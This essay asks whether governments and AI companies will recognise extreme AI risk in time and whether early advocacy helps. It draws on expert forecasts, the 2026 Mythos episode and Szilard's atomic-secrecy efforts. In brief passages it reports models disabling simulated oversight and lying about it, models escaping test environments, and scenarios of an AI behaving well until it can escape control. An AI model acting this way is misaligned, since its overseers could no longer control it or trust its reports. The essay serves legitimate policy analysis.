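# Will governments and major companies notice the risks of advanced AI in time, and does early advocacy matter?

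## What would it mean for powerful actors to notice AI risk in time?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, including AI research. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of data and can then write, translate, program or operate a computer without being designed separately for each task. Their makers want to get from these models to superintelligence, and some executives believe they are close. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in autumn 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thinks coming models could automate AI research and so improve themselves, which might quickly take them past human ability.

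An extreme risk is a risk of catastrophe on a global scale, whether from people misusing AI or losing control of it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover both in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of the research by more than 100 experts. They note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They define loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, the systems must be able to undermine control, they must tend to do so (because someone told them to, or because training left them with goals their developers never intended), and people must have deployed them where they can do harm.

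Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a permanent loss of human control, although models in laboratory tests had already switched off simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions more recent reports of models breaking out of their test environments and hacking into real companies. Such incidents are much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but they involve some of the same elements.

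### How large is the risk?

Experts disagree widely. The estimates below come from Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026; "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of disaster); The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026); and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish summary of a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts.

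| Who | What happens | By when | Probability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | within a decade | above 10% | Harford |
| Nine expert forecasters, 2023 | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% | The Irish Times |
| 89 "superforecasters" and other experts | AI causes extinction | end of the century | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
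| AI forecasting programs | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | under 5% | Harford |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Gothenburg | extinction, or an equally permanent loss of control | 2050 | 60–80% | Omni |

The rows define disaster differently and use different deadlines, which explains part of the spread, but most of it reflects real disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about the technology, calls 10% "not unreasonable" and adds that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that no validated model supports any of these figures, and that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to justify it to those who disagree. They concede that by the time concrete evidence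 exists, it may be too late.

Other critics dispute the underlying view of AI more than the numbers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and reject treating it like a separate species. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to machines. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models is smarter than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and that this is enough for his argument that the trend will pass human level at some point. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks talk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and sees the greater danger in a few firms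 controlling everyone's information.

Officials can be unconcerned about extreme AI risk because they have never heard the case for it or because they have heard it and found it weak. A briefing solves the first problem but may have no effect on officials who already find the case weak.

### Why the date of noticing matters

Powerful actors are the governments and companies whose decisions largely determine how advanced AI is developed and deployed, chiefly the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the leading developers. Early advocacy means efforts to inform or persuade them before the danger is widely accepted or has caused visible harm. Its value depends on how aware of the danger these actors would have become without it, and when. Nobody can observe this unaided awareness.

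If governments and companies would notice AI risk in time and respond sensibly without prompting, years of briefings and open letters add little, and the people behind them might have done more good in technical research. But a modest amount of early persuasion could help a great deal if they would otherwise notice too late or respond by racing one another. Writers on AI risk were already debating in 2013 whether the world's elites would cope on their own.

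People who disagree or are unsure about the size of the risk from advanced AI can still ask whether powerful actors would notice a real danger in time. But the smaller the danger is, the less useful early notice is and the more the harm from a false alarm matters.

### What counts as noticing

"The government is aware of the risk" can mean almost anything, from a line in a minister's speech to a law. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, offers a scale for a single policymaker:

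- **Level 0:** knows that serious people think there is a big problem.
- **Level 1:** believes that AI threatens human existence.
- **Level 2:** works on the problem.
- **Level 3:** works on it even at some cost, or alone.

Many people don't meet even Level 0. Segerie, who runs CeSIA, a French think tank that lobbies on this subject, writes that his typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below that level. He discloses the conflict of interest and tells readers to discount his account accordingly. He cites Senator Josh Hawley as an example of the top of the scale. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require testing of the most capable systems, even though the administration of Hawley's own party was moving in the opposite direction.

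The steps call for different kinds of work. Gabriel Alfour devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan to approach legislators directly. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) complains that most policy organisations act as though persuasion were the hard part, when most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the claim that it could end humanity. In Segerie's terms, Alfour thinks the shortage is at Level 0. Pinker and LeCun, by contrast, know that serious people are worried, but stop short of Level 1 because they disagree. The scale has no separate place for people who disagree, because it treats conviction as progress.

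It also mixes belief with behaviour. A commenter on Segerie's essay proposed an eight-step version, which Segerie accepted, with separate steps for agreeing privately and agreeing publicly. Outsiders can usually see only public agreement, so any count of worried lawmakers will miss those who keep their worry to themselves.

Convincing a government takes more than convincing one minister. Segerie aims to convince the hundred or so people who set direction, plus the roughly one thousand staffers, advisers, think-tank researchers and journalists around them. He argues that a president tends to believe something close to the average of what his advisers believe, and that a law works only as well as the office that enforces it.

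For groups, a more useful concept is the "risk awareness moment", which Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed in 2023. It is the point after which concern about extreme risks from AI is so high in the relevant audience that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. By extreme measures he means steps that are unthinkable in current politics or very burdensome, such as checking what every major computing cluster is being used for. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A safety agreement between companies may require only that their leaders be alarmed, while national regulation requires concern among people inside government and perhaps the public.

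Guest's definition doesn't specify what causes the alarm. It could be a warning shot (a visible failure or misuse of AI that stops short of catastrophe), but it could also be a series of small scandals, a persuasive politician, a film, or a steady stream of startling research results. The change may happen overnight or over years, or it may never happen if AI improves so fast that the public has no time to revise its beliefs.

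Concern about one danger does not automatically carry over to another, either. Guest imagines a public that fears faulty AI in nuclear weapons systems but is indifferent to losing control of much smarter machines. Segerie describes a milder case from his own meetings. Anthropic's Mythos model drew ministers' attention in 2026 and helped him talk about cyberattacks, but then "people stopped there".

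### Why awareness may bring no action

Guest gives three reasons why governments or companies could understand the danger fully and still fail to deal with it.

Measures against AI risk may take too long to put in place. Laws, inspectorates and treaties are slow to build even when people badly want them, and many proposals that specialists favour look hard to carry out quickly.

An actor who notices the risks of AI may still judge the benefits worth them. People who come to believe that AI could be powerful enough to be dangerous will often also believe that it could be enormously useful. Guest gives the example of someone who hopes AI will greatly extend human life and who cares mostly about people alive today. That person might accept a higher chance of disaster so that people alive today don't miss out on longer lives. Others hold that technical progress is nearly always good and regulation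 nearly always bad, though Guest suspects that this outlook mostly keeps people from becoming alarmed in the first place.

Rivals such as the United States and China might both prefer that each limit its largest training runs, but still fail to reach a deal because neither can be sure the other would keep its word.

A slow legislature could in principle succeed if it started sooner. Starting sooner does not help a government that has weighed the risk and accepted it. It helps two distrustful rivals only if they use the extra time to find a way to check on each other.

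### The timing condition

Three dates and durations settle whether an actor moves in time. Let N be the date at which it becomes aware unaided. Let L be the lag from awareness to effective action, which includes drafting, negotiating, passing and enforcing. Let W be the last useful date, the latest by which a measure must be in force to reduce the risk. Action comes in time only if

N + L ≤ W.

"Only if" matters here. An actor can satisfy the condition and still do nothing, or do something harmful, for the reasons Guest gives.

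Early advocacy can affect this in three ways. It can bring N forward, because a minister can hear the case from a trusted adviser before an accident happens. It can shorten L, because an alarmed parliament can start debating at once if someone has already drafted the bill. It can also change what the actor does once aware. A president who learns of advanced AI only as a weapon may order a race, but one who has also learned that nobody yet knows how to control it may seek an agreement.

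The first two routes have a threshold. The shortfall, S, is N + L − W. If S is zero or negative, the measure would arrive in time without advocacy. If S is positive, advocacy must reduce N + L by at least S for the measure to arrive in time. A campaign that gains less fails on that measure, even if it changes many minds. It may still get a lesser measure with a later deadline in place in time, because each measure has its own W. For example, rules on who may train a very large model are no use once someone has trained it, but vaccine stockpiles may be worth having long afterwards.

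Nobody knows W for AI. Common Dreams reports that Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Critics who see AI as a normal technology would say there is no such deadline. A commenter under Segerie's essay used an AI model to search submissions to a United Nations consultation, and quotes one from the Korea AI Safety Institute warning that regulation after the fact may no longer be feasible past a certain level of capability or deployment. If that is right, W could pass without anyone noticing.

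The terms also depend on one another. Guest points out that the events most likely to cause a risk awareness moment, such as a catastrophe short of extinction or visibly powerful systems, would probably happen when AI was already close to being able to cause the worst outcomes. N would then fall just before W, leaving hardly any time for L. Fear does shorten L by making governments act faster. But Segerie expects the clearest evidence, if it arrives, to come when development is too rushed and positions too entrenched for anyone to act on it, which would lengthen L when it most needs to be short.

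Moving N forward also has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed, while governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work. Convincing a minister years ahead of the evidence gives them more time to act, but they will spend some of it working from a poorer understanding of what the systems can do.

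## Why expect governments and companies to notice unaided, and why doubt it?

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with smarter-than-human AI, wrote down an argument that the world's elites would cope with advanced AI unaided. He credited its basic structure to another researcher, Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily agree with the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse it either, but wanted help in investigating it. By "elites" he meant leading decision-makers in government and business. The argument has three premises:

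1. Visible signals will probably precede human-level AI.
2. If elites see such signals, they will probably take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, they will handle the creation of AI well.

Muehlhauser thought there was a more than 10% chance that no visible signals would come. He also thought that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably be insufficient.

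Modest doubts about each premise add up, because the argument needs all of them:

P(success by this route) = P(signals) × P(measures, given signals) × P(success, given both).

Someone who gives each factor 80% ends up with about 51% overall. Things could still go well in another way, for example if advanced AI turned out to be easy to control.

### Will there be visible signals?

One reason to expect governments and companies to notice unaided is that AI usually improves gradually. New ideas tend to need years of tweaking before they work well, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics has mostly improved smoothly. Opinion shifts when machines match human performance, and such results should become more frequent and cover more tasks as human-level AI gets closer. Researchers could also chart how well AI systems improve themselves.

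Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected much the same. He describes a future in which it becomes fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with people in all areas is coming. In this scenario, researchers move to more relevant work and governments grow more concerned. His statement is one of several that Muehlhauser gathered in *Elites and AI* (2013), though Muehlhauser did not claim that the collection was representative.

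Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had a very different picture, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a small team has some deep insight, works on it out of sight, and creates an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI becomes vastly more capable within weeks or hours, so nobody outside the basement has anything to react to until it is too late. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, quotes this description from a 2011 debate and thinks the scenario, at least if taken literally, now looks very unlikely.

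Events since then support him. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company did not release it to the public. Two weeks later Farrell (2026) wrote in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that commentators on Europe mostly agreed that large-scale risks from AI had arrived. Rinehart (2026) recalls in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* that when he told someone from the national security world he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade, the person laughed and said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." People were alarmed by AI well before anyone had lost control of a superintelligence, which counts heavily against the view that there would be no warning at all.

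But outsiders knew about Mythos because Anthropic chose to tell them. Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* cites a July 2026 plan in which the European Commission acknowledges that the availability of the most advanced capabilities often depends on opaque processes. A less forthcoming company could have had a similar model for months without governments knowing. Signals from the final, most dangerous stage of development may be harder to see than those so far, especially if AI systems are doing much of the research by then.

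### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017) that a signal can also be visible without settling whether there is danger. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly the same as advanced AI.) He begins with an experiment published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had eight groups of three students complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the groups neither reacted to the smoke nor reported it, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look panicky, so people glance at the others to see whether they are worried, but the others are also trying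 to look calm.

Yudkowsky expects no equivalent of a fire alarm for AGI. Smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, but people who hesitate over smoke will leave when an alarm rings. He thinks this is because everybody then knows that everybody else has heard it, and nobody will look foolish for walking out. With AGI, he expects that people will be able to explain away every sign. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine could play excellent chess without general intelligence. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, relied on more general methods and worried him more, but anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought.

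Yudkowsky doubts that experts can stand in for the alarm. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed team is ready, but everyone else judges how close it is from what they themselves know. Yudkowsky also describes a panel where famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He took this to mean that most of the panel had no worked-out model behind their confidence.

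Inconsistent expert forecasts are one reason to doubt that governments will notice the risks of advanced AI in time. In a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% only after 121 years. A commenter pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. That could explain some of the inconsistency, but a government would still struggle to plan around either forecast.

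In a long reply, Katja Grace, who led the survey, accepts that fear of embarrassment probably makes people too slow to respond to danger, but denies that they need an alarm to overcome it (Grace 2021). Real fire alarms often fail to do what Yudkowsky says they do. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people accompanied by actors stay in their seats even though an alarm is also ringing. Grace thinks concern usually rises gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few brave people speak up early, making it less embarrassing for others to follow. She admits that this process doesn't look obviously adequate for the challenge of AI.

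Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain until shortly before AGI, with the heads of prestigious AI groups still writing articles arguing against worry. Grace expected the evidence and the discussion to keep developing in the meantime. So far she has been closer to the truth. By autumn 2026, Meta's chief AI officer was announcing that superintelligence was coming. But Yudkowsky was right that no sign would bring agreement. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe still range from below 1% to above 60%, and officials who wait for experts to agree may never act.

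Early advocates could also matter on Grace's account. If the people who speak first make it easier for others to follow, they may have caused some of the awareness that looks unaided in 2026. Yudkowsky argues that early advocates matter because acting will never become comfortable, so somebody has to act while it still looks odd.

### Will elites act on what they see?

Optimists could point to earlier dangers that governments took seriously, such as asteroids, and to the large sums now spent on climate change. They could also argue that people in power have a selfish reason to act, since an AI catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else.

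Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, emphasized in the statement Muehlhauser collected that even people who care nothing about the distant future have a self-interested reason to prevent a disaster in their own lifetimes. Sinick added that only two nuclear weapons had ever been used although more than 10,000 existed, that powerful people tend to be more rational than most, and that information about AI's dangers was becoming easier to find. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, argued that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and conquered the world, whereas nobody benefits from an AI that escapes control and kills everyone.

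The economist James Miller thought that rivals could understand the risks and race anyway. Suppose the American and Chinese militaries can each build superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and going quickly makes it more likely that the AI destroys humanity. If China goes slowly, the United States is tempted to hurry and win. If China hurries, the United States may hurry too rather than let China win. China faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both hurry even though both would prefer an agreement to go slowly.

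Miller's passage has no numbers, but a simple inequality shows where he and Sinick part ways. Let *g* be the extra chance of winning that a country gains by hurrying, *P* the value it places on winning, *h* the extra chance of global disaster, and *D* the loss it would suffer in one. Hurrying is tempting if

g × P > h × D.

Sinick in effect assumes that *D* is so large for everyone that the right side exceeds the left. But a country that hurries ignores the harm to others, so it will take risks it would reject if it counted everyone's losses. Learning more about AI may not help much either, because it can raise both *P* and *h*. As Guest noted, people who come to see AI as dangerous often come to see it as useful too.

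Miller had a similar worry about companies. He imagines a racehorse that is unlikely to win, and a gambler who knows that the world will end if she loses. The gambler should bet everything on her, since the bet will either pay off or stop mattering. An investor in dangerous AI may reason the same way and ignore the outcomes in which everyone dies. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but didn't say why. The argument does seem to apply only to an investor who cares very little about staying alive, or who thinks that the disaster will happen whether or not he invests.

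Sinick also looked for evidence in history, and it was less reassuring than his own optimism. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarises his research on past crises. He and Muehlhauser compared each case with AGI on six features, including whether the threat's timing was unpredictable, whether it required difficult coordination and careful preparation, and whether policymakers had strong personal reasons to solve it. The 2008 financial crisis resembled AGI closely enough to be "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers would succeed with AI. It hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it. Senior officials ignored Brooksley Born's warnings about excessive borrowing, and some risks went unaddressed because no agency considered them its job. Sinick's study of the crisis was shallow and relied on one book, so it supports little more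 than his cautious conclusion.

People may also remember the failures better than the successes. Schubert (2016, *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*) uses "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K bug. He suggests that the bias arises because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because people confuse forecasts of what will happen with warnings about what will happen if nobody acts.

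Schubert makes a limited claim. The bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried, and other reasons could outweigh it. He accepts that people do sometimes sleepwalk, and lists five circumstances that make it more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who matter cannot easily observe it.
- They can observe it, but it doesn't seem pressing enough to displace more immediate concerns.
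- Conflict or free-riding gets in the way.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

He gives AGI as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe. Miller's race is an example of conflict, and researchers who think AI is very hard to control would say that it is also technically difficult. AI could plausibly meet all five conditions, so pessimists about it may not be suffering from the bias.

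Readers offered the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 crisis as counterexamples to Schubert's view. He answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than people expect. Settling that would take a fair sample of past predictions, which nobody in the discussion had. Averted disasters are also hard to use as evidence that people notice risks unaided, because a gloomy forecast can defeat itself by frightening people into action, as Schubert himself notes. If programmers fixed the Y2K bug because others had spent years warning about it, the episode shows that people respond to warnings but is little evidence of what they would have done without them.

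The best-known case for optimism about AI has the same problem. Barnett disputes "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society won't notice the danger until a few insiders save it. In 2023 alone, the United States issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held a summit, Congress held hearings, leading scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction, and others signed an open letter calling for a pause. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless. Barnett infers from the timing that the main cause was the new language models rather than any special effort by campaigners. The timing does suggest that, but the statement and the letter were attempts to persuade powerful people, so they can't be examples of what happens without persuasion.

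In 2026 governments again acted on what they saw. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn’t building* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, and three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide because someone had supposedly found a way around the safeguards. But *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) describes an administration struggling to settle on a policy. Officials had been interested in clamping down after large companies with early access warned about the danger to critical infrastructure, but then met resistance from figures aligned with Silicon Valley.

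### The case against waiting for a wake-up call

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns people in AI policy against counting on a dramatic event to make their proposals politically possible. He opens with France's response to Germany in the 1930s. The French took the threat seriously and hurried to complete the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the German border, but in 1940 the German army went around it through the Ardennes. Leicht gives several reasons why AI might produce no useful shock, or the wrong one.

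Safeguards could prevent the small disasters that would serve as warnings without preventing the large ones. If models refuse most harmful requests, amateurs will give up, and the first people to get past the safeguards may be determined groups able to do enormous damage. Near-misses, such as an AI almost giving correct instructions for a weapon, are unlikely to serve as warnings instead, because they rarely make national headlines. Job losses may build up too slowly to shock anyone, with slightly fewer openings each year. By the time enough people are out of work to force a political response, it will be too late to prevent the losses.

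A disaster involving AI may not look like an AI problem. When a cyberattack causes blackouts, people see the blackouts first and learn only much later, if ever, that the attackers used AI. The natural response is therefore to improve computer security rather than regulate AI models. The same could happen with an engineered disease, because investigators may take years to trace its origin. For this reason, Leicht wants policy organisations to get much better at quickly identifying AI's role in a disaster.

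The public may instead focus on a different issue. A faked video that causes a stock-market panic could make AI a mainstream political concern without drawing attention to loss of control. Leicht thinks the first shock matters most, because parties will have taken positions and drafted laws before a second one arrives. He advises specialists to build alliances with unions and others who may suddenly become central to the debate.

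Mythos partly confirms this and partly contradicts it. A company's announcement of what a model could do changed the debate in Washington without a catastrophe, so a shock does not always require deaths. But much of the response stayed within cybersecurity. A policy brief from Europe's Political Economy Programme (2026) called the new models a "genuine wake-up call" and recommended faster patching, better monitoring and better handling of incidents. These measures make sense against hackers but do little about an AI that its developers cannot control. According to Tech Policy Press, Europe had come to see a need to build its own AI as well as regulate it, which could mean more competitors in the race. Segerie, whose own meetings with ministers got no further than cyberattacks, says the attention Fable 5 attracted was brief.

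Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares expect this pattern to continue. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not first make a clumsy mistake that gave people a chance to stop it. Any survivable disaster would almost certainly involve a much weaker system, so people could blame the disaster on that system's particular faults. If they are right, a warning shot can make officials take AI more seriously without convincing them that superintelligence is dangerous.

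Political change could also come more slowly, without a single shock. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* predicts that American politicians will see from polling after the November 2026 midterm elections how much voters cared about AI, and will enter 2027 feeling that they must act before the next election. But voters' concerns would shape the resulting law, and voters may care more about jobs than about extinction.

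### Will the measures be good enough?

The hopeful argument depends on elites succeeding at handling the risks of AI, as well as trying to. Its supporters could say that elites have simple ways to find good advisers, such as checking who has won a Nobel prize, and that arms races can be overcome. They could also say that early AI systems could help solve the safety problems of later ones.

Christiano argues that each new problem in controlling AI should be only a little harder than the last, with slightly worse consequences for failure, so people will have had practice. He also argues that companies have an incentive to solve these problems, because a company that cannot control its system well cannot get full value from it. As long as control is unsatisfactory, the company has as much reason to improve it as to make the system more capable, and more reason if control is very poor. On this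 view, ordinary commercial pressure would achieve much of what early advocates hoped to achieve, although Christiano also described ways this could go wrong.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought that even if AI and AI safety both progressed steadily, some AI would probably become intelligent enough sooner or later to escape its controls. Mainstream elites might then make a last-minute attempt to slow AI down and find better methods of control, but it would probably come too late. Christiano's incentives work only while people can see that control is inadequate. They give no protection if a system behaves well until it can escape, because its owners will think the problem is solved.

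Yudkowsky doubts the scramble for a different reason. He argues, in his "law of continued failure", that an institution that is failing badly will not suddenly become competent when nudged, because one that could respond well would have avoided such a bad mistake in the first place. This is too strong as a law, since Schubert's examples are of people who did much better once the danger was close. It is more persuasive as a warning against plans that depend on a government ignoring a problem for years and then getting every detail right in a hurry.

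Barnett is far more confident. In 2023 he estimated a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as testing them in simulations or examining their internal workings. He expects such rules to get stricter as evidence accumulates. But rules adopted close to 2035 may come too late if advanced AI arrives in the next few years, and he does not claim that the methods would catch every deceptive model.

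Events up to late 2026 could not settle this premise, because nobody had yet had to control a superintelligence. The record does show that people can be concerned about a risk without being able to address it. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that various officials in Washington share the authors' fears but cannot solve the problem unless far more officials in the United States and abroad join them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect future AI risks to be harder to deal with case by case than Mythos.

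Barnett expects AI regulation to come even without campaigning, so he worries more about clumsy laws like the Digital Millennium Copyright Act than about having no laws at all. Congress passed that act in 1998 with strong support from both parties, and its ban on bypassing copy protection applied even to people who were infringing nobody's copyright. If he is right, advocates can do more good by helping to draft AI laws well than by campaigning for them.

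## What did the atomic scientists' early warnings achieve?

The atomic bomb is one of the best-documented cases of scientists foreseeing a dangerous technology and trying to prepare governments for it. The bomb gets its power from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atom such as uranium. If each split releases more than one new neutron, and these split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction can release enormous energy almost at once. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He and others spent those years trying to hide discoveries from Germany, interest the British and American governments in the bomb, and finally limit its use.

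The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, warns against treating the case as a guide to AI. The scientists did most of this work during a world war, and their invention was a weapon from the start. A government at war has more reason to listen to people who offer it a weapon than to people who advise restraint.

### The secret patent

Szilard was quick to act on bad signs. When Hitler came to power in January 1933, Szilard was living in Berlin with two suitcases packed. He took a train to Vienna one day before the Nazis began stopping and questioning passengers at the border. In London that September, he read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed talk of atomic energy on an industrial scale as "moonshine". Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed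 a street. He had already read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, so he could picture what a chain reaction might lead to.

Almost nobody shared Szilard's excitement. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he might get money for such a fantastic idea in Russia, but not in England. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried and failed to raise the £2,000 Szilard wanted for testing the elements one by one. In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction. He could keep it secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty, which sealed it in 1936. Ord finds that the patent had very few consequences. It played no part in Britain's decision to take atomic weapons seriously a few years later.

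Accounts differ on what Szilard hoped to achieve by patenting the nuclear chain reaction. He wrote that he wanted to keep the idea from becoming public. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that he thinks Szilard mainly wanted military experts to examine the idea and pay for research. Grace published a study of Szilard in 2015. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report*, she could not determine the patent's purpose, but concluded that it neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Other physicists thought of the chain reaction without Szilard's help. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau did in 1934, and three more did within about a week when news of fission spread in January 1939.

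The Admiralty had a reasonable excuse for doing nothing. In 1934 nobody knew of any process that would release the extra neutrons needed for a chain reaction, so Szilard's patent described what would follow if one existed. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks his critics had good grounds at the time. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram to cancel his letter.

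An official in 1934 would have struggled to tell Szilard's warning from those of cranks, and Szilard could not have supplied the evidence needed to tell them apart. But Wellerstein believes that Szilard's five years of thinking left him better prepared than anyone else to see what fission meant.

### The attempt to keep fission quiet

Szilard now wanted the physicists most likely to think of a chain reaction to keep silent about it. He meant to start with Enrico Fermi, an Italian who had just moved to New York, but spent a week or more in bed with a fever. By the time Szilard recovered, Fermi had raised the possibility of a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington. Fermi answered "Nuts!" when their colleague Isidor Rabi passed on Szilard's plea for secrecy.

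When Fermi called his 10% chance of a chain reaction remote, Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume it was real and take precautions.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, suggesting that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss such results only among themselves. A month later he borrowed $2,000 from a friend and rented a gram of radium. In one afternoon, he and Walter Zinn confirmed that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Fermi's group found the same. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked it to delay publication. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority.

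The French published on 18 March. Fermi now saw no point in delaying publication, but Szilard wanted to keep waiting. He reasoned that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to agree to secrecy, since otherwise he would be giving away his own results and receiving none in return. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois about the results after making him promise to keep quiet. Rabi found out that this physicist knew them, which made secrecy look hopeless and was one reason the head of Columbia University's physics department eventually decided to publish everything.

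The plan failed because one laboratory, Joliot-Curie's, did not cooperate. His team published again on 22 April, this time with a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of large explosions. On the same day, the German authorities held a secret meeting on fission, which led immediately to a project in the war office. Grace concludes that the French publication caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes.

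Szilard was more successful at keeping discoveries secret when fewer people had made them. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Fermi had found that graphite works well, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and ruled it out, so they depended on heavy water, a rarer moderator, from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft journal letter explaining how to turn the common form of uranium into the element later called plutonium. Szilard saw that this would be a much easier way to get bomb material, and Turner agreed to delay publication. Ord thinks the letter would probably have been published if Szilard had not already been known for worrying about secrecy.

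It is hard to say how much this slowed Germany. Soviet scientists published correct measurements for graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently overlooked them, so they might have overlooked Fermi's too. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation (averaged over the ways things could have gone), but may have made little difference in the end because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The silence also alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed prominent names beginning to disappear from the journals in 1940 and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

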